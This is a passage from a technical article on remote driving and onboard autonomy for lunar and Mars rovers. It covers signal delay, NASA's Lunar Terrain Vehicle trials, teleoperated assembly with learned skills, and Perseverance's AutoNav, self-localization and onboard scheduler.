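A rover on the far side of the Moon needs a relay satellite to communicate with Earth. The relay the paper describes would sit about 65,000 km beyond the Moon, so a signal from Earth would have to travel past the Moon and back to reach the rover. The round trip at light speed would therefore take about 3.4 seconds. The paper gives 2.6 seconds as the best case, but that figure fits a rover on the near side.

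In a separate experiment, Mellinkoff and colleagues tested the effect of frame rate with three operators and almost no delay. Searches took an average of 125 seconds at six frames a second, 151 at five and 240 at four. The drop from five frames to four lengthened the search by more than half. A weak radio link that limits the frame rate could make a rover hard to drive even from orbit around the Moon.

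Delay had a smaller effect in NASA's studies of a Lunar Terrain Vehicle, a rover for astronauts that people on Earth can also drive. Litaker and colleagues simulated the Moon's south pole, with its rocks, craters and low Sun. In April 2023, eight operators followed marked paths of 250 to 520 metres, first with no delay and then with a 4-second delay. They had a single camera on a mast and about 15 minutes of practice at each delay. In August, two operators drove with delays of 6 and 8 seconds while other participants played astronauts working near the rover. These two had about three hours of practice at each delay, and their map also showed where the rover's current steering would take it.

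| Round-trip delay | Operators | Average speed, including stops | Time to cover 6 km | Rocks hit per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3.24 km/h | 1 h 51 min | 54 |
| 4 s | 8 | 2.56 km/h | 2 h 21 min | 63 |
| 6 s | 2 | 2.03 km/h | 2 h 57 min | not analysed |
| 8 s | 2 | 1.76 km/h | 3 h 25 min | not analysed |

NASA requires the vehicle to cover 6 km a day under remote control and would like 8. At any of the average speeds, the vehicle could do this with many hours to spare. Sunlight may be a tighter limit, since the report estimates that a journey planned to avoid shadows could take more than 20 days.

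In the April study, the 4-second delay slowed the operators mainly because they stopped more often. When the rover was moving, it averaged 3.55 km/h with the delay and 3.80 km/h without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The operators used the brake 3,873 times with the delay and 453 times without it. Five of the eight drove by moving, stopping and then waiting. Following a marked path needs fewer decisions than searching for a rock, which may explain why a 4-second delay hurt performance less here than a 2.6-second delay did in Colorado.

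The collisions are more worrying than the speeds. Most of the rocks that the rover hit were 15 to 37 centimetres high and unlikely to cause serious damage at once. But with the delay, it also hit 53 larger rocks over 15.2 km, any of which could have damaged it severely. At that rate, it would hit about 21 such rocks on a 6 km drive, compared with about 18 without the delay. The study found no significant difference in collisions between the two conditions, so the delay cannot be the main cause. The operators had little training and only one camera, the shadows were deep, and several operators said they found it hard to judge the height of a rock.

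The results for 6 and 8 seconds do not show the effect of delay alone, because the people, training, displays and tasks had all changed since April. On NASA's workload questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 100, the August operators averaged 37 with a 6-second delay, while the April operators had averaged 54 with no delay.

On the August drives, with an 8-second delay, the operators usually set a steady speed of 1 to 1.5 km/h and planned their turns about 12 seconds ahead. The rover still flipped over in a crater on one drive, and on another it overshot a turn and got stuck on a crater rim. The operator freed it with a short burst of power while a simulated astronaut stood 4 to 5 metres in front. If the rover had shot forward at 1 metre a second, it would have reached the astronaut before a stop command could arrive from Earth. The astronauts had an emergency brake and used it when they thought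 the operator had missed a hazard.

Astrolab and Lunar Outpost are now developing such rovers for NASA (Spaceflight Now, *Next-gen astronaut Moon rovers aim for deployment ahead of Artemis 4 crew*, 2026). According to Xinhua, NASA plans to send both rovers to the lunar south pole in 2028, where people on Earth will drive them to map the area before astronauts arrive. Litaker and colleagues expect the real vehicle to detect hazards by itself, which their simulated one could not do. A rover that brakes for a rock without waiting for a command from Earth can stop in a shorter distance, because it doesn't keep moving during the communication delay.

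### Assembling a structure with learned skills

Building a base involves contact between parts, and even a 3-second delay is far too long for a person to react to that contact. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (Dinc, Heidersberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does most of this kind of work using movements learned from people. The robot is an arm on a four-wheeled vehicle, in a hall in Luxembourg with a floor of crushed basalt and lamps that imitate the low polar Sun. The operator works 760 km away at the university TU Wien in Vienna. The internet link has a round-trip delay of only about 21 milliseconds, so software adds enough delay to bring the total to 3 seconds.

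The task is to extend the frame of a mock lander. The robot picks up an aluminium rail, lifts it clear of the ground, places it against the lander and presses it into two clips. Each step is a separate skill.

The robot learns the skills through learning from demonstration, in which a person performs a task with the robot and software works out a general movement from the recordings. The researchers recorded five demonstrations of each skill through a hand controller, capturing both the forces and the path. They did this in a laboratory with no communication delay, because a delayed operator would have moved hesitantly and the robot would have learned the hesitation.

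Replaying a recorded movement would fail if the rail lay somewhere new. The software therefore describes each demonstration twice, relative to the starting point (where the rail lay) and relative to the goal (the clips), and gives more weight to whichever description varied less. Suppose that, near the end of the movement, the demonstrations agree to within 1 millimetre relative to the clips but only to within 30 millimetres relative to the starting point. Weight is inversely proportional to the square of the spread, so the description based on the clips counts 900 times as much. If the two descriptions point to places 10 centimetres apart, the combined target is only about 0.1 millimetres from the one based on the clips. At the start of the movement, the rail's position counts for more.

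The software also works out each new target from the arm's actual position, so an obstruction does not make the arm push harder and harder. If the robot instead replayed the movement on a fixed schedule, a target moving at 5 centimetres a second would get 10 centimetres ahead of an arm held in place for 2 seconds. An arm that behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre would then push with 50 newtons.

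The robot uses a camera on its wrist to find the parts by their printed markers. Low light and imperfect calibration caused errors of up to 1.6 centimetres, too large for pressing a rail into a clip. The robot therefore switches to visual servoing near the goal, as the Mission Robotic Vehicle does when it lines up its tool.

An operator who sees the robot going wrong can correct it without stopping it. The software blends the two movements:

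combined velocity = (1 − α) × robot's velocity + α × operator's velocity

The operator's share, α, is zero while the hand controller is still and rises smoothly towards 1 as the operator moves it faster. Suppose the robot is moving the arm forward at 4 centimetres a second, the operator steers left at 2, and α is 0.25. The arm then moves forward at 3 centimetres a second and left at half a centimetre a second. But with the 3-second delay, the arm has travelled 12 centimetres from where the operator saw it by the time the correction arrives. The operator can therefore use blending to shift a slow approach to one side, but not to correct the last centimetre before contact.

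If a skill fails altogether, the operator steers the arm directly with force feedback. A control method called the time-domain passivity approach keeps the delayed forces from making the arm oscillate. A coloured overlay on the video helps with parking the vehicle by showing which places the arm can reach easily.

The researchers also built a three-dimensional view of the site in which software marks rocks and craters. The software missed several in the test hall, probably because its training pictures came from different cameras. In another view, the operator can move a skill's start or goal by hand and watch a simulated robot try the skill before the real one does. The researchers have yet to connect this preview to the live model of the remote site.

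The paper shows that the parts can work together on a realistic task, but it gives no success rates or completion times for the learned skills, the blended corrections or direct control. It therefore cannot show how often the operator would have to step in or how much time the learned skills save. Dinc and colleagues report that operators using direct control had to move slowly because they could not tell where the gripper would end up, and that watching several camera windows was tiring. A planned study will compare the three-dimensional view with an ordinary screen.

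The 3-second test delay is also at the low end of the 3 to 10 seconds the paper gives for the Moon. Over a link like VIPER's, the learned skills would run just as fast, but an operator who had to take over might wait three times as long to see the result of each movement.

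## Driving a rover on Mars

Mars rover teams usually send one set of commands a day, while drivers of the lunar rover VIPER will send a new command about every five minutes. The signal delay between Earth and Mars rules out continuous steering, but it does not explain why teams send commands so rarely.

### One sol, hour by hour

The table shows how a sol might go for Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021 to collect rock samples. The example times follow the rover's clock and assume that a signal takes 10 minutes each way.

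| Time at the rover | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Commands for the sol arrive from Earth |
| 11:00 to 15:00 | The rover drives to a new place and photographs it |
| 16:00 | An orbiter passes overhead and collects the pictures |
| 17:00 | The pictures are on Earth |
| 17:00 to 23:00 | People plan the next sol |
| 23:00 to 9:50 | The finished plan waits for the next chance to send it |
| 9:50 | An antenna on Earth sends the new commands |

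The new commands arrive 18 hours after the orbiter collects the pictures. Signals travel between the planets for only 20 minutes of that time, and would travel for 45 minutes if Mars were at its farthest. Even if signals arrived instantly, this rover would still get one plan per sol.

Planning takes hours because many people have to agree on what the rover will do and check that it has enough time, power and memory. They also decide the order in which it sends data. According to Space Daily's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC*, pictures that people need for the next decision, such as pictures of a possible drilling site, go first. Planning takes about six hours for Perseverance and an average of six to seven hours for Curiosity, NASA's other working Mars rover. NASA's *Sols 3757-3758* describes a Curiosity plan finished in 4 hours and 6 minutes as close to a record.

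Working hours on Earth add to the wait. A sol is 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the pictures arrive 40 minutes later each day by California time. After the landing, about 350 people shifted their working hours to match, but the mission asked them to do this for only three months, according to *NASA's Perseverance rover team will have to live on 'Mars time'*. If the pictures arrive at 3 p.m. and the team doesn't start planning until 8 the next morning, it finishes at 2 p.m., six hours after the deadline for sending the commands.

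The team avoids an idle sol by writing one plan for two sols, which NASA calls restricted planning. The rover can drive on the first sol, but the team cannot choose rocks for it to study on the second because they have not yet seen the new location. Faster planning can therefore save a whole sol if it lets the team finish within the working day. In *Mars 2020*, Pyrzak, Abarca and colleagues (2020) list a five-hour planning timeline among the aims for Perseverance's ground software.

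Problems on Earth also interrupt rover operations. In July 2023, Curiosity spent a three-sol weekend without instructions because a transmitter on Earth had failed, as Free (2023) explains in *Planning Take Two*. The rover was healthy and waited. In January 2025, wildfires near JPL stopped Perseverance's operations for twelve days, according to *Roving on the Edge* by Maimone, Verma and colleagues.

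### The relay orbiters

Perseverance can exchange commands and basic data with Earth directly, but pictures would take far too long that way. It sends them at up to 2 million bits a second to an orbiter, which relays them to Earth with its larger antenna. According to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*, the rovers are out of sight of Earth for about 12 hours a day. Some orbiters can transmit to Earth while they listen to a rover. The others have to collect the data first and then turn their antennas toward Earth, which adds to the delay.

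An orbiter 400 km above Mars stays in view of a rover for at most about 17 minutes per pass. The two busiest orbiters together serve the rovers on three to seven passes a day, so they provide less than two hours of daily contact.

NASA lost contact with MAVEN, one of the five relay orbiters, on 6 December 2025 and ended its mission on 3 June 2026. The table gives the average amount of rover data each orbiter relayed per day.

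| Orbiter | Through 2025 | February to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace Gas Orbiter (ESA) | 1,563 megabits | 2,228 megabits |
| MAVEN (NASA) | 898 | 0 |
| Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter (NASA) | 448 | 851 |
| Mars Odyssey (NASA) | 170 | 107 |
| Mars Express (ESA) | backup only | backup only |
| Total | 3,078 | 3,186 |

The remaining orbiters have made up the data volume lost with MAVEN, but the network now has less spare capacity. *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.'* reports that MAVEN had carried nearly 18% of the science data from the surface in just over 8% of the relay sessions. Odyssey, one of the remaining orbiters, has been at Mars since 2001. If an orbiter passes over hours after a drive, the pictures are delayed by that long. NASASpaceflight's *NASA loses contact with MAVEN, Perseverance continues roving around Jezero* (2025) reports that both rover teams had to adjust their planning.

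In September 2026, NASA hired the American company Blue Origin to build a dedicated relay orbiter. Xinhua's *NASA awards Blue Origin contract to develop Mars telecommunications network* (2026) gives a price of up to about $700 million, with delivery by the end of 2028 and service at Mars by 2030. The orbiter could shorten a rover's wait for a relay pass, although signals would still take just as long to travel between Earth and Mars.

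### What a permanent link would change

Suppose a rover had a permanent link to Earth with a 20-minute round trip, and people drove it by move-and-wait in steps of 5 metres. At Perseverance's usual pace, each step would take about 3 minutes. If people needed another minute to look at the new picture and choose the next step, each cycle would last 24 minutes. In four hours, the rover would take 10 steps and cover 50 metres.

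On 19 June 2025 (sol 1540), Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, its record for a single sol. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) says the drive took about 4 hours and 24 minutes. A rover driven by move-and-wait would have covered 55 metres in that time.

Light time matters less if people can plan longer steps. In spring 2024, Perseverance crossed ground that was too difficult for its self-driving software, and each sol people sent it only as far as they could see a safe route. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report an average of 43 metres for these drives in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*. Driving that far takes about 28 minutes. With a permanent link, a 20-minute signal round trip and an hour of planning for each drive, people could have sent the rover on two such drives in four hours, doubling its daily distance without shortening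 the light time.

### How the rover drives itself

People choose the destination and mark a series of waypoints on pictures taken from orbit, although the language model Claude has drafted the waypoints for some drives. They also draw "keep-in" and "keep-out" zones. Within these limits, Perseverance's navigation software, ENav, finds the way. (NASA uses the name AutoNav for the self-driving system as a whole, on this and earlier rovers.) ENav repeats the following steps:

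1. Two navigation cameras, mounted side by side, photograph the ground ahead.
2. The software works out distances from the two pictures and builds a map of heights.
3. It lists possible paths and ranks them by how well they lead towards the goal.
4. It checks the best-ranked paths for safety, one after another, until one passes.
5. The rover drives a short distance along that path while the software processes the next pictures.
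6. The software compares pictures to measure how far the rover has really moved.

The distances in step 2 come from the shift between the two pictures. A near rock appears in noticeably different places in the left and right pictures, and a distant one in almost the same place:

distance = camera separation × focal length / shift

If the two cameras are 40 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a rock that shifts by 80 pixels between their images is 5 metres away, and one that shifts by 20 pixels is 20 metres away. If the software misjudges the shift by one pixel, it misplaces the near rock by about 6 centimetres but the far one by about a metre. This is one reason to plan only a short way ahead and then look again.

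The map stores one height for each patch of ground. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) calls it a 2.5D map because it cannot show the space under an overhanging rock.

Perseverance cannot steer while it is driving, so every path consists of turns on the spot and arcs of constant curvature. In the simulations that *MLNav* (2022) describes, the software considered 14 turns, each followed by one of 11 arcs 3 metres long and then by a second arc, also chosen from 11. This gives 1,694 possible paths (14 × 11 × 11).

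Calculating exactly how the rover's six wheels and suspension would settle at every point on all these paths would take too long. Instead, *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) explains, the safety check calculates each wheel's lowest and highest possible positions and assumes the worst combination. Suppose the rover's underside is 60 centimetres above its wheels' lowest points, the wheels could be resting 10 centimetres below the surrounding ground, and a rock between them rises 35 centimetres above that ground. In the worst case, the gap between the rock and the underside would be 60 − 10 − 35, or 15 centimetres. If the rover needs at least 20, the software rejects the path, even though the real gap might be 25.

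If the best-ranked paths all fail the safety check, the software has to work down the list, which can take a long time. *MLNav* tested a ranking learned from simulated terrain. On complex ground, the software needed 25% fewer safety checks with this ranking, and its success rate was about the same. The ranking changed only the order in which the software checked paths, and the check stayed as strict as before.

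### Measuring slip and stopping

A wheel can turn without moving the rover. Visual odometry, the method in step 6, therefore ignores the wheels. The software picks out features such as pebbles, finds them again in later pictures, and calculates what movement of the rover would explain their new positions. Comparing this with the commanded distance gives the slip:

slip = 1 − measured distance / commanded distance

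If the wheels turned far enough to drive 1 metre but the pictures show that the rover moved 40 centimetres, the slip is 60%. Until 2024, Perseverance stopped an autonomous drive when slip reached this level. The software also enlarges the area where each wheel might end up to allow for the slip expected on a slope, so a path between two rocks may pass the safety check on firm ground but fail it on sand.

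Eight times a second, another check compares the rover's actual tilt with a limit of 25 degrees. At 3 centimetres a second, the rover moves only about 4 millimetres between checks. The drive also ends if a wheel motor draws too much current, which may mean that a rock is blocking the wheel.

JPL's engineers call any such interruption a fault, but many are routine. They expect every autonomous drive to end with one when driving time runs out. A fault that occurs because the software finds no safe path usually means that it has successfully kept the rover from crossing an obstacle.

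The map is less useful for judging soft ground. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that a slope can have a safe shape and still make the wheels slip. At a site called Midtoya, Perseverance's wheels slipped more than 94% on slopes of around 20 degrees. At that rate, wheel turns that would normally move the rover 100 metres move it less than 6 metres. The scientists had wanted to study bedrock there but decided to go elsewhere.

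### What "90% autonomous" means

Maimone and colleagues state that Perseverance has done over 90% of its driving autonomously. That figure seems inconsistent with their own table, which covers the mission up to sol 1710 in December 2025.

| Drive mode | What the software does | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL | Steers around obstacles and keep-out zones | 31,857 m | 75.3% |
| GUARDED | Follows the path from Earth but stops before an obstacle | 257 m | 0.6% |
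| UNGUARDED | Follows the path from Earth, whatever the onboard map shows | 9,911 m | 23.4% |
| AVOID_KOZ | Steers around keep-out zones only | 0 m | 0% |

(The shares add up to 99.3%, and the table does not account for the rest.)

An earlier table by Verma and colleagues, up to sol 1265, resolves the contradiction by splitting up the unguarded driving. For 15.3% of the total distance, the rover followed a path from Earth while its software mapped the terrain but did not act on the map. Another 8.1% used visual odometry without mapping, and 1.1% used neither. The 90% figure includes the 15.3%:

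75.1% avoiding obstacles + 0.6% guarded + 15.3% unguarded with mapping = 91.0%

So the larger figure counts all driving during which the software assessed the terrain, even if the rover would have driven on whatever the result. Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026) write more carefully in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* that the mission has used the self-driving system "to execute or evaluate" 90% of the distance. The software chose the path for about 75% of the distance, and even then people had chosen the destination and marked the zones to avoid.

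The share is also a poor measure of how much autonomy the delay requires. Perseverance averages 93 metres an hour when it avoids obstacles itself and 82 when it follows a path planned on Earth. Verma and colleagues explain that drivers often choose autonomous driving because it is no slower. Some of that 75% must therefore have been ground that people could see well enough to plan the path themselves.

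### From Sojourner to the distance record

NASA's first Mars rover, Sojourner, drove 104 metres in 83 sols in 1997. It could detect rocks in its way using laser stripes that it projected onto the ground. Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, had the first version of AutoNav. According to *Neural Radiance Maps for Extraterrestrial Navigation and Path Planning* (2026), they had to take pictures, then work out a path, then drive along it. They used AutoNav for only about 5% of their distance.

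Perseverance has a second computer with a special chip for processing pictures, so it can plan the next part of its path while driving. Mars Daily's *Perseverance Mars rover to use AutoNav in new self-driving mode* gives a top speed of 120 metres an hour, compared with about 20 for Curiosity with an older version of AutoNav. According to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*, Perseverance crossed a boulder field half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time earlier rovers would have taken.

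In spring 2022, Perseverance drove just over 5 km in about a month, more than it had covered in the 13 months since landing. Self-driving was only part of the reason. The mission also cut back its scientific work during that month to leave more time for driving, as Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023) explain in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*.

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance passed Opportunity's record of 45.16 km for the farthest distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). It ended that sol, its 2,006th, at 45.22 km. Perseverance took five and a half years to break the record, while Opportunity had taken almost 15 to set it (collectSPACE, *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world*, 2026).

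Perseverance has averaged 22.5 metres per sol, about one eighteenth of the farthest it has driven in a single sol. It stops for weeks at a time to study and drill rocks, and better driving software does not shorten those stops. Lunokhod 2 went almost as far on the Moon in less than five months, with a much shorter communication delay and drivers who spent far more of their time driving.

### When people move the limits

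In late 2024, Perseverance reached 75 metres of ground so featureless that visual odometry kept failing. The method worked 99.83% of the time from landing to sol 1710, but this stretch accounted for 34 failures, 42% of the total. Because of these failures, the software could not determine whether the rover was stuck, so it ended the drives on sols 1339 and 1342 early.

For the drive on sol 1347, the planners switched off the protection that stops the rover when visual odometry fails. They required visual odometry to work only once every 20 metres, instead of every metre or so. They chose 20 metres because the ground had proved firm and because, according to the rover's design specifications, it can still free itself after turning its wheels that far without moving forward. Visual odometry kept failing for the first 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with enough features to track.

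The software could not have made this decision because it had no measurement that distinguished a rover driving normally over bland ground from one digging itself in. People could refer to the earlier drives and had time to look up what the wheels could withstand.

The limits on slopes changed more gradually. At first, the self-driving software would not plan a path that would tilt the rover more than 16 degrees. Engineers had based this limit on a test rover's worst results on pure sand. The limit worked for three years, until Perseverance entered steeper and rockier ground on 20 March 2024. The software often found no safe path there, so people planned the drives themselves for two months.

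The engineers raised the limit to 20 degrees on 18 April and reduced the required gap under the rover from 25 to 20 centimetres. Autonomous driving did not resume until 24 May, when the rover reached a flat riverbed, so the new limits alone had not solved the problem. In August, the rover began to climb towards the crater's rim, and its first two uphill drives stopped short. The engineers then raised the limit to 24 degrees, after thousands of simulated drives had shown no loss of safety.

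The emergency limit, at which the rover stops itself, stayed at 25 degrees. The margin between the planning limit and the emergency limit therefore shrank from 9 degrees in 2021 to 1 degree.

After the change, the software stopped reporting that it could find no path, but four of the next five drives ended early because the wheels were slipping too much. The engineers then gave the rover several tables of expected slip. People choose the table that fits the ground, and the rover may then continue with slip of up to 80%. A 60% limit would have stopped it repeatedly on ground where most of the wheels' turning produces no movement.

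The need for testing also limits how much the rover may decide for itself. In August 2025, Perseverance received 14 changes to its driving software. Engineers had removed several motors from its twin on Earth to find out how long the motors would last, so they could not finish testing the changes in time. They sent the software with the untested features switched off.

### Where Spirit got stuck

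Stopping keeps a rover safe only if it can move again. In spring 2009, Spirit's wheels broke through a thin crust into soft sand. One of its six wheels had failed three years earlier, and the rover had been dragging it since. JPL's engineers spent months testing ways to free Spirit, using a test rover in a sandbox, before they tried them on Mars in November. A second wheel failed during those attempts. In January 2010, NASA gave up trying to drive Spirit out.

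Signal delay did little harm here, because the engineers could spend months on each question. The bigger problem was the limited time before winter, because Spirit ran on solar power and could no longer drive to a slope that would tilt its panels towards the low Sun. It last contacted Earth in March 2010, after driving 7.7 km in all.

A person watching live might not have seen the danger either, because the crust hid the sand. Stopping as soon as the wheels began to sink might have helped. Perseverance now measures its slip on more than 99% of its driving, but the sol 1347 drive shows that the rover still depends heavily on people to judge correctly when it can skip the measurement.

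### Finding its place on the map

Visual odometry measures each short movement, and small errors in these measurements add up. After a long drive, Perseverance may be up to 35 metres from where its software places it, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). The software allows for this by enlarging every keep-out zone as the rover's position becomes less certain.

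If two such zones lie 25 metres apart and the uncertainty is 8.4 metres, the software extends each zone towards the other by 8.4 metres, which leaves a passage of 8.2 metres. If the uncertainty reaches 12.5 metres, the passage closes and the rover stops, even though the gap may be safe.

Until 2026, only people could correct the rover's estimate of its position. The rover sent a panorama to Earth, and specialists matched it with pictures from orbit. JPL says this could take a day or more, mostly because of the daily cycle of communication passes and planning.

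Nash and colleagues describe software that lets the rover do the matching itself. The method, called global localization, converts five pairs of pictures that together show the rover's surroundings into a view from above, then slides that view over the orbital map to find where the brightness and heights match best. In a test on panoramas from 264 earlier stops, its estimate of the rover's position was within 0.93 metres of the specialists' 99% of the time.

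Perseverance's main computers are too slow to run the software that calculates the rover's position, so it runs on a phone processor that the rover had used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor is not built to withstand radiation, and some of its memory has become unreliable. Engineers therefore have the rover run the calculation at least twice and compare the results. At first the results had to be identical, and the rover rejected an otherwise good position because two runs differed by 1 millimetre. The engineers later accepted differences of up to 10 centimetres.

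On 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive, the first run failed because of a corrupted picture, but the next two gave matching results. The rover changed its estimated position by 1.27 metres and reduced the uncertainty from 8.4 to 1.5 metres. That reduction would widen the passage in the example above from 8.2 to 22 metres. A second test on 16 February, after a 36-metre drive, also worked.

The February tests show that Perseverance can make a correction in minutes instead of waiting a full communication cycle with Earth. They do not establish JPL's claim that the rover can now drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth, because both tests followed fairly short drives. The longest distance Perseverance had driven without people reviewing its progress was still 699.9 metres, over three sols. The rover also needs an orbital map of the ground ahead, and the map for these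 tests covered a few square kilometres at most.

Maimone told collectSPACE that by October, Perseverance's newest software could check the rover's position in the middle of a drive. He expects the next improvement to come from dealing with sunlight. When the rover drives towards the Sun, glare in its navigation cameras forces it to park by mid-afternoon.

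## Letting Perseverance set its own timetable and choose targets

AutoNav chooses Perseverance's path during a drive. Since 5 October 2023, other software on the rover, the On Board Planner, has decided when the drive starts, what happens if it ends early, and when the rover sleeps. JPL calls the whole system, including the tools people use on Earth, Simple Planner. People still send a new plan every sol or every few sols, but the planner can change the timetable many times before the next plan arrives.

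### Why a fixed timetable leaves the rover idle

Until then, people had controlled every Mars rover with a master sequence, a list of commands that fixed the times of its activities, naps and heating. To write one, they had to predict how long each activity would take and how much energy it would use. A drive takes longer if the rover has to find its way around rocks, and motors and instruments take longer to warm up before use on a cold day. An activity that overran could drain the battery or delay the next one, so people assumed cold weather and slow progress, then added a margin.

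As a result, the rover often finished early and waited. Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* cites a study of Curiosity in which activities used on average 28% less than planned. If all of that was time, the rover could in principle have done 39% more work (1/0.72 = 1.39). Waiting also drains the battery, because Perseverance uses more power awake than its nuclear generator supplies. It has to nap during the day to recharge.

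### How the planner builds a schedule

People send the rover a list of up to 100 activities. Each has a priority, a period in which it may start, an expected length, and a list of the energy and equipment it needs. It may also have conditions, such as running only if the drive has succeeded. The planner then works through the list:

1. It takes the activity with the highest priority that does not yet have a place in the schedule.
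2. It starts with the period that people have allowed and rules out any time when the equipment is busy, the rover would draw too much power or the battery would run too low.
3. It adds the heating that the activity needs and makes sure the rover will be awake.
4. It gives the activity one of the remaining times, usually the earliest. If there are none, it leaves the activity out.
5. It moves on to the next activity without changing the ones it has already placed.

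Because of step 5, the planner can miss a better schedule. Suppose two activities each take an hour. The more important one can run at any time between 12:00 and 15:00, and the other can run only from 12:00 to 13:00. The planner puts the more important activity at 12:00 and drops the other, although both would fit if the more important one began at 13:00. A search with backtracking would move it. People can avoid the problem by changing the priorities or by not allowing the more important activity to start before 13:00.

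*Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) calls this a "priority-first non backtracking scheduler". The main reason for the design is the rover's slow computer, whose 133-megahertz processor also runs about 90 other tasks, including AutoNav. Ten activities can run in about 3.6 million orders, but the planner has to find a place for each activity only once. In the first year, each new schedule took an average of 6 seconds, according to *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025).

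A second program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule. About once a second, it checks whether the next activity can start. It starts the activity early if the rover is idle and everything is ready, and waits if a motor is still too cold, so it can handle small changes without a new schedule.

The planner makes a new schedule when:

- a new plan takes effect or the rover wakes up
- an activity fails, or the rover has to abort it
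- an activity ends much earlier or later than expected
- the controller has delayed an activity for too long
- a timer runs out, which happens about once an hour while the rover is awake.

### A drive that ends 40 minutes early

Suppose people ask Perseverance to drive, photograph its new surroundings and study a rock with its laser. They also ask it to film passing dust devils, but only if it has time and energy to spare. The battery must hold at least 1,000 watt-hours when a relay orbiter passes over at 16:00.

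In this example, driving uses 3 watt-hours per minute more than sleeping, and staying awake without driving uses 2 more than sleeping. At 11:00, the planner predicts that the battery will hold 1,020 watt-hours at 16:00. The 20-minute film would lower that by 40 watt-hours, so the planner leaves it out.

The drive ends at 12:20 instead of 13:00, which triggers a new schedule. The shorter drive has saved 120 watt-hours, and warming up the cameras for 10 minutes uses 20, so the battery would now hold 1,120 watt-hours at 16:00. The film fits into the new schedule and lowers the predicted charge to 1,080 watt-hours.

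| Activity | Schedule at 11:00 | New schedule at 12:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 11:00 to 13:00 | Finished at 12:20 |
| Warm up the cameras | During the drive | 12:20 to 12:30 |
| Photograph the surroundings | 13:00 to 13:30 | 12:30 to 13:00 |
| Study a rock | 13:30 to 14:10 | 13:00 to 13:40 |
| Film dust devils (optional) | Left out | 13:40 to 14:00 |
| Sleep | From 14:10 | From 14:00 |
| Battery at 16:00 | 1,020 Wh | 1,080 Wh |

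With the planner, the rover does more and still has more energy left. A fixed timetable would have kept it awake and idle until 13:00, and it would have reached 16:00 with 1,060 watt-hours and no film.

People could have made some of this change themselves if they had a permanent link to the rover. If a signal took 10 minutes each way, they would learn at 12:30 that the drive had ended. Even if they decided instantly, a new command would not arrive until 12:40, and half of the 40 minutes would be lost. But Perseverance normally has no such link, and people would have to watch the rover all day to use one. Parjan and Gaines cite the limited opportunities for communication as a reason for scheduling on board.

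### What people still decide

The planner cannot invent an activity. It starts command sequences that people have written, and it can change their timing but not their content.

| Decision | People on Earth | Planner on the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Choose them and write their commands | Leaves out any that do not fit |
| Importance | Set priorities and mark some activities as optional | Places activities in order of priority |
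| Timing | Set the earliest and latest times | Chooses the exact time |
| Order | Specify which activities depend on others | Can change the order of the rest |
| Heating | Supply tables of the heating each device needs | Decides when to heat, and for how long |
| Sleep | Set the lowest permitted battery charge | Decides when to sleep and wake |
| Relay passes | Set the times | Schedules everything else around them |

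Scientists can give a time-critical observation a narrow window, or give the rover most of the day if the timing does not matter. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes a dust-devil film that the rover made two hours earlier than planned, when conditions were better. The planner had found room for the film earlier in the day, within the limits the scientists had set, but it had not judged the weather.

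### What the mission gained

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run more than 400 plans covering over 700 sols, and that it revised its schedule an average of 16 times a day. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) gives a range of 5 to 55 schedules per sol. These numbers show how heavily the mission relies on the planner, but they don't measure how much more the rover achieves with it.

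*The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the rover now spends significantly less time idle. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) cites a paper that found the planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. Any such percentage depends on an estimate of what Perseverance would have done on a fixed timetable, because no second rover covered the same ground without the planner.

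Optional activities could account for part of the gain. An earlier talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), describes an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, up to September 2025. The rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to its required activities. Some of them might have fitted into a fixed timetable too, so the planner may not account for the full 7.7%.

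The figure also leaves out the reduction in sols spent only on recharging, which Chien considers the more valuable benefit. On sols 942 and 947, soon after the planner took over, Perseverance tried to collect rock samples and failed. Moffi and colleagues report that the planner shut the rover down after each attempt, saving about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge. The rover could therefore try again on the next sol instead of spending it recharging. Before launch, a mission study estimated that the planner would shorten the main mission by about 70 sols, or roughly 7% of the planned one and a half Martian years.

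The planner also lengthened drives, by up to 75 metres, because the rover could start early and keep going if its battery had enough charge. The extra distance came to almost 800 metres in about the first year, roughly 6% of the 13 km the rover had driven under the planner by January 2025.

At first, the rover wasted some of the energy the planner saved, because a full battery cannot store any more. Parjan and Gaines estimated in the early months that this waste came to 20% of the savings. The planner could also keep the computer running to stop the battery from charging past its limit. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, notes that this drained the battery more than burning off the surplus as heat would have. One remedy was to add more optional activities so that the rover could use the energy on the same sol.

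### Testing before the handover

JPL began developing Simple Planner in 2016 but did not have it ready when Perseverance landed in 2021. The delay helped with testing, because engineers could rerun real plans from about 500 sols on Mars with the planner in control.

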